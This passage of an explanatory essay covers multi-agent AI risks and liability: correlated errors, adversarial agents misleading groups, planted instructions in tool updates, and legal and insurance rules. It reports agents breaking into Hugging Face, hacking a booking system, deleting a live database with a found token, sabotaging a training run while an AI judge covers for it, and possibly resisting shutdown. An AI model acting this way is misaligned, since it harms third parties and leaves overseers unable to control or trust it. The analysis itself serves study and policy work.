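independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured errors on 50 questions and found a ρ of 0.68 between agents using the same model. Ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Across different models ρ was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2. Recruiting more agents barely helps, because the formula levels off at 1/ρ. Even a million agents with a ρ of 0.40 would be worth only 2.5 independent ones. If ten strangers' agents all tell the box maker that a customer is creditworthy, it may have little more than two opinions.

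*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, however independently they work. These correlations are therefore weaker evidence of a shared flaw than they appear.

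Using models from several companies may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlation among models from the same company and among larger models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that the company made no difference to the correlations it measured. Two highly capable models from different companies were more alike than two weak ones from the same company. The studies disagree about whether the company matters, but both suggest that correlation increases as models improve. In any case, a box maker can choose only its own model, and it usually can't tell which model a stranger's agent runs on.

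### Abilities that appear only in combination

Suppose one agent asks a bakery chain when its Elm Street shop can take deliveries, and learns that nobody is there on Sunday evenings. Another agent, posing as a contractor's scheduler, asks an alarm company which local jobs it has booked, and learns that the shop's alarm will be off for maintenance this Sunday. Each company's agent has answered a routine question. If the same hidden operator sent both questions, it now knows when to break in. Neither company's privacy check would have raised a warning, because neither company had both facts.

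Agents can combine skills as well as facts. One may find a software flaw while another holds a working password and a third can reach the internet. *Under the Influence* (2026) says OpenAI's agents succeeded in the Hugging Face break-in largely because they shared information and persuaded each other to follow risky plans. This is good evidence that a group can do more than its members, but weaker evidence about dealings between companies, because all those agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking related tests.

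Reid and colleagues cite a warning that a group of specialised agents could cross a danger threshold that none of its members has reached. A company that tests only its own agent could therefore correctly find no dangerous ability in it, even if the group it works in has one. A LessWrong post, *system level safety evaluations*, mentions a related result from the AgentBreeder project, where some multi-agent systems were less safe than their components.

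### How numbers change the risk

A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents make 45 pairs and 100 agents make 4,950, so a tenfold increase in agents produces 110 times as many pairs. If a failure needs three agents, as the break-in might, 100 agents contain 161,700 possible groups of three.

Most of these pairs never interact. A bakery's agent, for example, has no reason to contact an airline's maintenance agent. If each of the 100 agents deals with six others, only 300 pairs interact, about 6% of the possible total. The 4,950 figure is the maximum number of direct relationships, and it doesn't predict how many will fail.

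Malice needs a different count. If m operators each independently have a probability p of being malicious, the chance that at least one of them is malicious is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If there are 100 operators and each has a 1% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is 63%. This calculation counts operators because agents with the same operator are not independent risks. If one company runs all 100 agents, the chance is 1%, and if ten companies run ten each, it is about 10%. A single malicious operator could still turn all of its agents against everyone else. The number of operators is hard to determine because one person may be using a hundred fake identities.

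A malicious operator somewhere in the population isn't necessarily a threat to the box maker. If 1% of operators are malicious, an invented rate, and the box maker deals with six, the chance that at least one of them is malicious is about 6%. But planted instructions can also arrive through intermediaries. If each of those six deals with five others, with no overlap, 36 operators are within two steps of the box maker, and the chance that at least one is malicious rises to about 30%. These calculations assume that operators are independent, but real ones aren't fully so, because a newly profitable scam tempts many of them at once.

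### One persuasive adversary in a group

A single dishonest agent can make a group less accurate even when the other agents are honest. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in which three agents debated exam questions for three rounds and then voted. The researchers gave one agent a wrong answer and told it to persuade the others. Accuracy fell by 10% to almost 40%. GPT-4o was the most resistant, but all the models tested are now well out of date.

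*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with six newer models, several of them small or inexpensive. Ten agents spent 16 rounds discussing a factual question, such as who wrote the novel *The Kraken Wakes*. In different runs, zero, one or three of the agents kept asserting the same false answer. After every round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents for its own answer.

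With no adversary, 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended on the false answer. One adversary raised this to 44.8%, and three to 60.5%. The honest majority gave little protection. When Huang and colleagues paired one adversary with one ordinary agent, the ordinary agent ended on the false answer 45.6% of the time. The rate was 39.3% in a group of ten on the same questions, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

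With three adversaries present, ordinary agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it openly in 19.7%. In the discussion, many asked polite questions about the false claim or ignored it. A company that monitored only the messages between agents would have missed most of the agents that had changed their answer.

More knowledge didn't reliably help either. On one set of questions, two models each answered 85% correctly beforehand. With three adversaries, one model ended up with the false answer on 25% of the questions it had answered correctly, and the other on 80%. A model's score on a knowledge test is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist a persistent liar.

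Nobody told these agents to check claims or warned them that anyone might lie, so the experiment measured their default behaviour in an open discussion. A group with a designated fact-checker might do much better.

Even without an adversary, discussion among agents makes their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared debates among three agents with a simple vote. Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point for two of the three model families, but it also made the agents more likely to all agree on a wrong answer.

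Studies that varied the size of the group disagree about its effect:

- *Who's the Mole?* (2025) put a malicious agent that hid its intentions into a coding team. Accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.31 as the team grew from three agents to six.
- *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) kept the share of agents built on the targeted model at one third. The attack spread more in groups of 15 than in groups of three.
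- *Persuasion from Within* (2026) placed one disruptive agent among four to eight ordinary ones. It did harm at every size, but the harm didn't grow steadily. Many groups never reached agreement.
- *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) had no adversary. Going from two agents to six raised accuracy on a set of maths problems from 53.4% to 56.6%.

Amayuelas and colleagues also found that the number of agents made little difference. The tasks and attacks varied too much for these results to support a general rule that larger groups are more vulnerable. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that interaction can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, and that these effects change nonlinearly with group size. This gives a reason to doubt that any simple rule exists, and a test with ten agents may be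 a poor guide to how a hundred will behave.

A single saboteur can do more damage when the agents are more capable. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) compromised one agent in a coding pipeline where nobody checked the work. With the smallest model, the sabotage made no difference because the pipeline mostly failed anyway. With a much larger model from the same family, the sabotage cut the success rate by 53.7 percentage points.

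All these groups differ from a real market in ways that could push the results in either direction. The researchers ran every agent themselves, so no operator had money at stake or a contract to enforce. A real box maker could phone the customer, look up an answer or stop dealing with a troublesome agent. But a real attacker could keep trying for months, use several identities and wait for a valuable order. Adversaries made up a tenth or a third of many of the groups, far more than the 1% assumed above.

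The experiments also provide little evidence about operators. Although ordinary agents often didn't know which peer was hostile, that peer had no real owner who was hiding, selling the agent or going out of business. The results are decent evidence that agents can easily mislead each other, but they can't be used to estimate how often orders between companies will fail.

### Tools written with AI

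Agents from companies that never deal with each other may use the same tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent connect to a *server*, a small program that offers one or more tools, such as a calendar or a price comparison. Anyone can publish a server, and other people's agents can use it without knowing much about who made it.

AI now helps to write many of these servers. For the UK AI Security Institute study *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from public sources, created between November 2024 and February 2026. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Reid and colleagues cite this as a trend in tools, but both percentages are shares of new servers. Across the whole period, Stein detected AI assistance in 28% of servers, which contained 36% of the tools.

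The 62% could include servers whose programmers only accepted a few AI suggestions as well as those whose programmers never read the code, so it doesn't show that AI built the servers alone. The method also depends on visible traces of AI help. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 69% of the servers with an AI co-author, which may partly reflect how consistently it leaves such traces. Better labelling could explain some of the rise, and any unlabelled AI code would make the true share higher.

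AI assistance may improve a careless programmer's code, but if the same model helped to write tools for many unrelated publishers, those tools could all contain the same mistake. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* that when one agent's output becomes another's input, trust in the final software depends on the whole chain that produced it. A box maker's agent that connects to a price-comparison tool relies on the tool's publisher, and possibly on a coding agent that the publisher barely supervised. If the publisher is anonymous or has moved on, there may be nobody to fix the tool when it starts giving wrong prices.

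### Why no company can see the whole system

Suppose someone plants an instruction in an update of that price-comparison tool. The bakery chain notices one odd web request. The box maker finds a strange sentence in a quote, and an insurer sees an agent ask for a file it doesn't need. Each company treats its own finding as a minor glitch. The connection would be obvious to someone who saw all three, but each company's logs cover only its own systems.

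Investigators could make the connection if companies shared incident reports. Each report would need to include the time, the tool and its version, the model, and the text the agent received. With three such reports, an investigator could see that the same update came before every incident, and the tool's directory could remove it. This works even if nobody knows who planted the instruction. But companies may worry that reporting a failure will lead to embarrassment or lawsuits. Reid and colleagues observe that companies systematically don't share what they learn from incidents, and suggest making reports a condition of joining a shared marketplace.

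A marketplace can also watch for patterns that none of its members can see, such as hundreds of agents switching supplier within a minute. It could then slow or pause trading, as stock exchanges do. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* calls for audits of how whole populations of models fail together, much as financial regulators examine risk across many banks. The open internet has no marketplace operator to monitor interactions between agents in this way.

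Testing has the same gap. According to City St George's, the London university where some of Flint's team work, safety testing still focuses overwhelmingly on single models. The box maker can build a pretend bakery agent and test against that, but its staff would probably give the pretend agent their own understanding of "delivery date". Joint testing would use the companies' real agents in a closed environment, and it could look for each kind of failure directly:

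- Place an order and check that both companies expect the boxes in the same place on the same day.
- Put a harmless marked instruction in one document and see which companies' agents repeat it.
- Change one price and count how many agents respond in the same way.
- Split the information needed for a forbidden task among several agents and see whether they assemble it.

The number of combinations limits how much such tests can cover. If testing one pair took an hour, testing all 4,950 pairs among 100 agents would take nearly seven months around the clock, and that doesn't include groups of three. The companies would have to concentrate on the pairs that deal with each other and on the most damaging failures. They would also have to repeat the tests. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test alongside a handful of others and six months later is competing with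 dozens for scarce slots.

Joint testing also depends on operators taking part. An operator that hides its identity has little reason to submit its agent, and one that plans to close next month won't be there for the repeat test. An agent can also behave well in the test but differently once real money is involved. So the box maker can learn something useful from a good joint result about the companies that took part, but very little about a stranger's agent that emails an order the next day.

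## Who answers for the harm

Some failures will get past every test, and somebody has to bear the loss. Suppose several businesses share a refrigerated loading dock, which they book by the hour through an online platform. A bakery manager wants 6 am on Friday, but a florist already has it. She tells agent A, which a procurement company runs for her, to get the slot "whatever it takes". Agent A passes the job to agent B, which a logistics company runs. Agent B finds a flaw in the platform that lets one customer cancel another's booking, and cancels the florist's. The florist's van is turned away, and $40,000 worth of wedding flowers wilt.

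Something similar may already have happened on a smaller scale. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class.

The question of who answers for the flowers can mean who caused the loss, who is morally responsible, who is legally liable or who can pay. A party causes a harm if the harm wouldn't have happened without its contribution. Moral responsibility also depends on what the party knew and could have done differently. A party is legally liable if a court can order it to pay, whether or not it deserves blame. Agent B cancelled the booking, but it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. The logistics company might be liable but bankrupt, and the platform might owe nothing even if it has plenty of money.

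### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article about government officials. He argued that so many people contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to find one who is morally responsible for the result. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses because of a combination of programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor testing. The policy institute Interface now lists this problem among the difficulties in assigning responsibility for AI agents.

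Five parties contributed to the loss of the flowers:

| Party | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Bakery manager (the user) | Asked for the slot "whatever it takes" |
| Procurement company (operator of agent A) | Let agent A pass on her words without adding any limits |
| Logistics company (operator of agent B) | Switched off human approval to save time |
| Model provider | Knew from tests that its model sometimes got around access controls, and didn't warn customers |
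| Booking platform | Left the flaw in place for a month after a customer reported it |

Suppose the flowers would have survived if any one of the five had acted differently. Then all five caused the loss, so it is more useful to ask what each of them knew. The manager probably meant that agent A could pay extra, and she had no reason to expect hacking. The platform is much easier to blame because it knew exactly what was wrong and could have fixed it.

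Thompson held individuals responsible for their own contributions to a decision, rather than holding only the person at the top or only the group responsible. This works for the florist as long as somebody did something wrong. But if the manager had asked politely, both operators had sensible limits, the provider had published its test results and the platform had never heard of the flaw, the flowers could still have wilted, leaving a $40,000 loss and nobody to blame. Nissenbaum therefore separated accountability from the duty to compensate. For some software she favoured *strict liability*, under which the maker pays for harm from a defective product even if the maker took reasonable care.

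The victim can also be one of the parties that contributed to the harm. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. Cursor supplied the agent and Anthropic supplied the model, but PocketOS was using the agent, and its token was in a file the agent could read.

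### Consequences that miss the agent

A human dispatcher who cancelled the florist's booking might lose her job, and knowing this would probably make her hesitate, but agent B has no job to lose. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) calls this mismatch *accountability asymmetry*, in which consequences fall on the people and organisations around an agent and not on the component that chose the action. Engineers can retrain agent B or shut it down afterwards, but this is a repair to a product. It doesn't give the agent a personal reason to behave well beforehand, even if the agent predicts that the flowers will wilt.

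DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, separates alignment, accountability and liability because people often treat them as substitutes. Alignment, or training a model to act as intended, changes the agent's behaviour. Accountability makes a person's future depend on their present decisions. Liability gives the company a reason to be careful, but it affects the agent only through the company's choices about how to deploy it.

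DeBardeleben partly supports holding the firm responsible rather than the agent, as with an autopilot. But he argues that the firm must act on that responsibility before any harm occurs, by limiting the agent's permissions, keeping its actions reversible and arranging independent review. Otherwise, the firm's responsibility mostly determines who pays afterwards. The process that proposes an action shouldn't be its only reviewer, and a second AI model isn't necessarily independent either. In one Anthropic simulation, an agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report this because it shared the agent's objection.

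Developers could in principle give agents something to lose, such as a lasting interest in staying in operation. DeBardeleben warns that such an agent might resist shutdown or hide its mistakes, so trying to deter it could make it harder to control.

The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how much deterrence is missing. It also assumes that a responsible organisation pays for a failure and improves its controls. If the logistics company is hidden or has dissolved, neither it nor the agent faces consequences, and the florist bears the loss.

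### What a victim has to prove

Liability rules vary between countries and between US states, but a few basic ones are widespread.

*Negligence* is carelessness that causes harm. The florist has to show that a party owed him reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused his loss. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, people in the state are generally responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that victims brought the injury on themselves. That exception could reduce a claim by a company like PocketOS.

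The florist may not have to explain what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. An agent that cancels a stranger's booking seems a fairly similar case. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. Hawthorne questions in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. The florist can't recover damages for negligence if everyone took reasonable care.

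The most familiar form of responsibility for those acting on one's behalf is that an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. This rule is hard to apply to software because it usually requires a wrong by the employee. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that courts generally can't assess whether an actor behaved legally unless the actor has some recognised legal status, which AI systems lack. The institute proposes giving agents legal duties without legal rights, so that a court could find that an agent broke the law and then decide who must pay.

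The companies in the chain do have legal status, but a business usually isn't liable for the wrongs of its independent contractors. The procurement company could argue that the logistics company was an independent contractor.

For contracts, the question is whether the agent had authority. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects this to depend on what the user actually delegated and whether the user set up the agent in a way that gave outsiders reason to think it had authority. The firm considers these questions unsettled.

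The rules on *undisclosed principals* also concern contracts. A procurement company that orders for a hidden customer is usually liable on the deal, as a human agent would be. The seller can usually pursue the customer too once it learns who that is. A box maker with an unpaid invoice could therefore demand payment from the procurement company without finding the bakery chain behind it, but would have nobody to sue if both were hidden. These rules don't help the florist, because he had no contract with any of these parties except the platform.

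*Product liability* concerns defects in the agent or its model rather than the conduct of whoever ran it. The victim can sue the maker, which is often much easier to find than the operator.

*Shared liability* determines how several liable parties divide the damages. Suppose a court assigns 40% of the fault to the logistics company, 25% to the platform, 15% each to the procurement company and the model provider, and 5% to the manager. If each pays only its own share and the logistics company can't be found, the florist recovers $24,000 and loses $16,000. Under *joint and several liability*, he can collect the whole $40,000 from any one of them, such as the platform, which then has to pursue the others for their shares. The defendants who can be found therefore bear the missing $16,000.

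A court also needs evidence to set those percentages. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that the law assumes a single agent with an identifiable developer. When agents choose their own helpers while they work, no person has picked the combination, and the deployer may not know which other agents took part. Srinivasan recommends recording every handover and suggests, as one option, a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. In the florist's case, that would be agent A's developer. This is somewhat unfair, since agent B did the hacking, but it would at least give the florist someone to pursue first.

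| Rule | Whom the victim must identify | If agent B's operator stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A careless party | The victim can sue only the other careless parties |
| Acting on another's behalf | The employer or principal, and enough about the wrongdoer to connect them | The claim usually fails |
| Undisclosed principal | The person or company that made the contract, or the party behind it | The claim survives only if another party to the contract is known |
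| Product liability | The maker or, in the EU, certain suppliers | The claim can go ahead without the operator |
| Joint and several liability | At least one liable party that can pay | The visible parties cover the hidden one's share |

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the florist sues in California, the logistics company can't defend itself by blaming agent B. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the hack, that something else caused the loss, or that the platform was more at fault.

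*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, quotes Krell, the bill's author, calling it a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law is simple, but its power is limited. It doesn't create a new right to compensation, so the florist still has to prove negligence or make some other claim. He also needs a defendant, and removing an excuse has no effect on an operator that never comes to court.

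Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, the law doesn't specify which company loses the defence. The text seems clearer than that, since it covers any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI alleged to have caused the harm. The gap is in dividing the blame, because each company can still present evidence that another was at fault, and the law provides no way to choose between them.

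### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The maker of a defective product is liable without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. Both factors could matter for an agent that works with other agents.

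The directive deals unusually well with missing defendants. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the maker's authorised representative, and sometimes against the company that stores and ships the product. If the victim can't identify any of these parties in the EU, he can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't do so within a month becomes liable, and the same rule applies to some online marketplaces. The victim has three years to sue from when he knows, or should know, whom to sue. But the right to compensation normally expires after ten years, so a defendant that stays hidden long enough can avoid liability.

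Other provisions help victims who can't see inside the software. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the defendant doesn't comply. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely. Companies that are liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable, and no contract can take away the victim's rights.

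But the florist would probably get nothing. The directive compensates only human beings, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, which includes a florist's stock. A couple who had bought the same flowers for their own wedding could claim. The directive doesn't cover the box maker's unpaid invoice either, because money lost on a bad deal isn't one of these kinds of damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also distinguishes harm to people from lost money, and notes that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses from their AI agents.

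The directive also doesn't apply to a business that only runs somebody else's agent. The business counts as a manufacturer if it builds the agent, puts its own brand on it, or substantially modifies it outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into use. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity, so someone harmed by an agent that a hobbyist built from such software might have no manufacturer to sue.

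EU countries have to write the directive into national law. Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI from 9 December and lets consumers claim for lost data (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government hadn't yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Broader liability rules specific to AI remain in dispute, and EU lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring them back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

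### Courts and lawmakers in 2026

A German court ruled in June 2026 that Google is liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers, and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". A court could apply the same reasoning to an agent that a company offers to the public. But the ruling is weak evidence of how courts will treat an agent that acts for an unknown operator, because the case concerned text rather than actions and Google was known to be the operator.

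After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than a dozen US state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, according to Axios. Criminal law may be a poor fit for such incidents. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, worries that an agent might commit what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This is most plausible where everybody took reasonable care, because a negligence claim doesn't require intent and a careless operator can still be liable to the victim.

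To close part of the gap in liability, Senator Josh Hawley wants to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy have since introduced the bill (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, who would be responsible even if they took reasonable care (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Both are proposals, and the Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. In early December, Rossini still saw essential gaps, especially for model developers (*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, 2026).

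### When a precaution costs more than the lawsuit

Liability is also meant to prevent harm by making carelessness expensive. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm, and a $20,000 precaution would cut that chance to 2%. The precaution would reduce expected harm by 8% of $1 million, or $80,000, which is four times its cost.

An operator that is hard to find and has little money sees a different calculation. If it has a 30% chance of being identified and owns $50,000, the precaution reduces the amount it expects to pay by

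0.30 × (0.10 − 0.02) × $50,000 = $1,200

It would be spending $20,000 to save $1,200. An operator that cares only about money won't do it.

In general, let d be the chance that the victim identifies the operator and wins, A the operator's assets, H the harm, C the cost of the precaution, and p₀ and p₁ the chances of harm without and with it. Under strict liability the precaution pays for the operator if

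d × (p₀ − p₁) × min(A, H) ≥ C

Better tracing doesn't solve the problem in this example. Even if victims could always identify the operator, the precaution would save it only $4,000, because it can't lose more than it owns. An operator with the full $1 million would save $24,000 even with a 30% chance of being identified, which is just enough to justify the precaution. An operator that is certain to be identified needs at least $250,000 in assets for the precaution to be worthwhile, and one with a 30% chance needs about $833,000.

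Courts could in theory make up for a low chance of identification by increasing the damages. If that chance, d, is 30%, raising them to about $3.3 million would restore the full $80,000 incentive for an operator that could pay, but would change nothing for an operator with $50,000.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is *judgment proof* if it can't pay what a court orders. Shavell showed that such parties take too little care under strict liability and engage too much in risky activity. The operator above expects to pay only $1,500 if it skips the precaution (30% of 10% of $50,000), so it would run the agent for a profit of $2,000 even though the expected harm to others is $100,000.

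Negligence can work slightly better than strict liability for poor defendants, because a party that takes due care owes nothing even if harm occurs. If the $20,000 precaution counts as due care, taking it saves the operator $1,500 in expected liability rather than $1,200. An operator certain to be identified then needs $200,000 in assets for the precaution to be worth taking, compared with $250,000 under strict liability. Neither rule gives an operator with $50,000 nearly enough reason to take it.

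Rich companies can have the same incentives if they put a risky agent in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. An operator that plans to dissolve next month is also nearly judgment-proof, however much money it has today. The formula leaves out reputation, criminal penalties and conscience, which make some operators more careful than it predicts.

### Operators, model providers or platforms

The argument for holding operators liable is that they decide what an agent may do. The logistics company gave agent B its permissions and switched off human approval, and it could have reversed either decision in a minute. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that whoever runs a model should answer for its actions, even if someone else made the model. Google would be responsible for the Chinese model Kimi if it ran Kimi on its own hardware, and a private individual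 would be responsible for DeepSeek if they ran it at home. Operators therefore couldn't avoid liability by choosing an open model.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) notes that neither developers nor deployers can fully anticipate what these systems will do. But even an operator that can't predict the exact hack can know that an agent with broad access and no supervision could do damage, so charging it for that damage isn't necessarily unfair. The stronger objection, from the calculation above, is that many operators are hard to find or can't pay. Supporters can reply that operators should have to provide money in advance or buy insurance, but this works only if somebody stops those that do neither.

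Model providers are much easier to find than unknown or short-lived operators, and usually much richer. An article in Lawfare argues that developers are best placed to prevent problems, through their choices about training and safeguards, and to spread the cost through their prices. The argument is especially strong for a flaw that affects many customers. If 1,000 operators would each have to spend $20,000 to guard against the same flaw, and the provider could remove it for $2 million, the provider's fix would cost a tenth as much. Roll Call reported that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does something similar for self-driving cars. According to interface, the Act moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough.

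Ramakrishnan argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that the threat of lawsuits gives AI developers a reason not to look for risks in their own models, or not to publish what they find. Developers are especially likely to do this under negligence, where a test report can show that the company knew of a risk. The objection is serious because society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks. Strict liability weakens the incentive to stay ignorant, because the provider pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the flaw, and so gains from finding it early. Some incentive remains, since a damaging report could still help victims prove that the model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan proposes that government bodies or neutral experts check that developers investigate risks properly, which seems a sensible addition to liability.

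Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI providers under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful. And a provider that releases its model openly can improve the model's training, but it can't supervise the model's use or switch off a copy on somebody's own computer.

Platforms and infrastructure companies deal with the operator as it acts, an advantage that model providers may lack. A marketplace can hold back a payment, a hosting company can stop a machine, and either can ask for a name before it accepts a customer. Axios reports that Lior would make hosts and deployers share liability when their choices contribute to the harm. The booking platform would clearly qualify, because it left a known flaw open for a month.

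It is harder to decide whether a host that did nothing wrong should be liable. Schneier's article contrasts publishers, which answer for what they choose to print, with carriers such as phone companies, which aren't liable for what callers say. A host that had to pay for all the harm its customers' agents did would have to watch them closely, and it might refuse small or unfamiliar customers. Lawmakers could limit these effects by making a host liable only if it ignores a warning or can't name the operator. The EU's rule for distributors already works much like this. The host would then have a reason to find out who its customers are without having to monitor everything they do.

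This conditional rule seems the most useful of the three against hidden operators, because it makes them more likely to be identified and gives the victim someone to sue if they aren't. It would fit well with making operators liable first and providers liable for defects in their models. It doesn't cover an operator that runs an open model on its own computer and avoids platforms that check names.

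### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require every operator to carry liability insurance, as most already do for drivers. Suppose an operator with only $50,000 has to buy $1 million of cover, and victims can always claim on the policy. If a $20,000 precaution reduces the insurer's expected payout from $100,000 to $20,000, an insurer that can check whether the precaution is in place can reduce the premium by $80,000. That discount gives the operator a reason to take the precaution, which it lacked when it could lose at most $50,000.

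The insurer has to check whether the operator takes the precaution. If it charges everyone the same premium, the operator gains nothing from the precaution and no longer risks its own $50,000. Shavell concluded that, in general, compulsory cover improves the behaviour of judgment-proof parties if insurers can observe how careful they are, but can make them less careful if insurers can't. An insurer could inspect an agent's permissions and approval settings, but the operator might change them afterwards.

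Insurance could also protect victims without exposing every operator's name. If an agent presents proof of cover with a policy number, the victim can claim from the insurer, which knows who its customer is. For short-lived operators, the policy has to cover harm that happened while it was in force, even if the claim arrives later. Some liability policies cover only claims made during the policy period, so they wouldn't help a victim who claims after the company has closed and stopped paying premiums.

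Insurance for AI agents is difficult to price because they don't yet have the long accident record that cars do, and agents that share a model may fail together. If an insurer covers 1,000 agents that each have an independent 2% chance of a $1 million loss, it can expect about 20 claims and would very rarely see more than 35. If a single flaw makes all of them fail in the same week, the insurer owes $1 billion. Insurers would probably respond with high premiums, low limits or exclusions for shared flaws, each of which would reduce the protection. They also commonly refuse to cover harm that a customer causes deliberately.

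The operators most likely to cause harm and disappear are also the least likely to buy insurance. Some countries compensate the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers from a fund that other motorists pay for through their premiums, and a similar fund could compensate the victims of unidentified agents. The European Union's directive permits countries to set up compensation schemes for people harmed by parties that are insolvent or no longer exist, preferably without public money. But careful operators would be paying for the ones that hide, and a fund wouldn't make hidden operators behave better. To do that, a platform or counterparty would have to turn away agents that can't prove they are insured.

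## Tying agents to accountable parties

A business that turns away uninsured agents needs a way to check which agents are insured. A policy number in an email proves very little, because any agent can copy one. Identity schemes try to solve this by having someone check the operator in advance and give its agent a credential that strangers can verify.

An early proposal, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), suggested attaching identifiers to some of what agents do, such as purchases, so that people could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues developed the idea in more detail. Their ID combines a unique identifier with *attributes*, which are any useful information about the agent, such as its safety tests, past incidents or the company running it. An aircraft's tail number similarly leads to its maintenance history.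 Each ID belongs to an *instance*, roughly one user's session with an AI system, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

### From the first check to the cancelled credential

Suppose the procurement company wants a credential for the agent that orders boxes for the bakery chain. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a design based on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the system behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". It would work roughly like this:

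1. **Someone checks the operator.** The issuer, such as Google or a specialist identity company, establishes who the procurement company is.
2. **The issuer and the operator create the credential.** A manager at the company logs in and registers the agent. One token then describes the manager and another describes the agent. The manager signs a third, the *delegation token*, which sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires. It contains a digital fingerprint of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different agent.
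3. **The agent presents it.** The agent sends the tokens to the box maker along with the order. It should also sign the order with a private key, because otherwise anyone who copied the tokens could use them.
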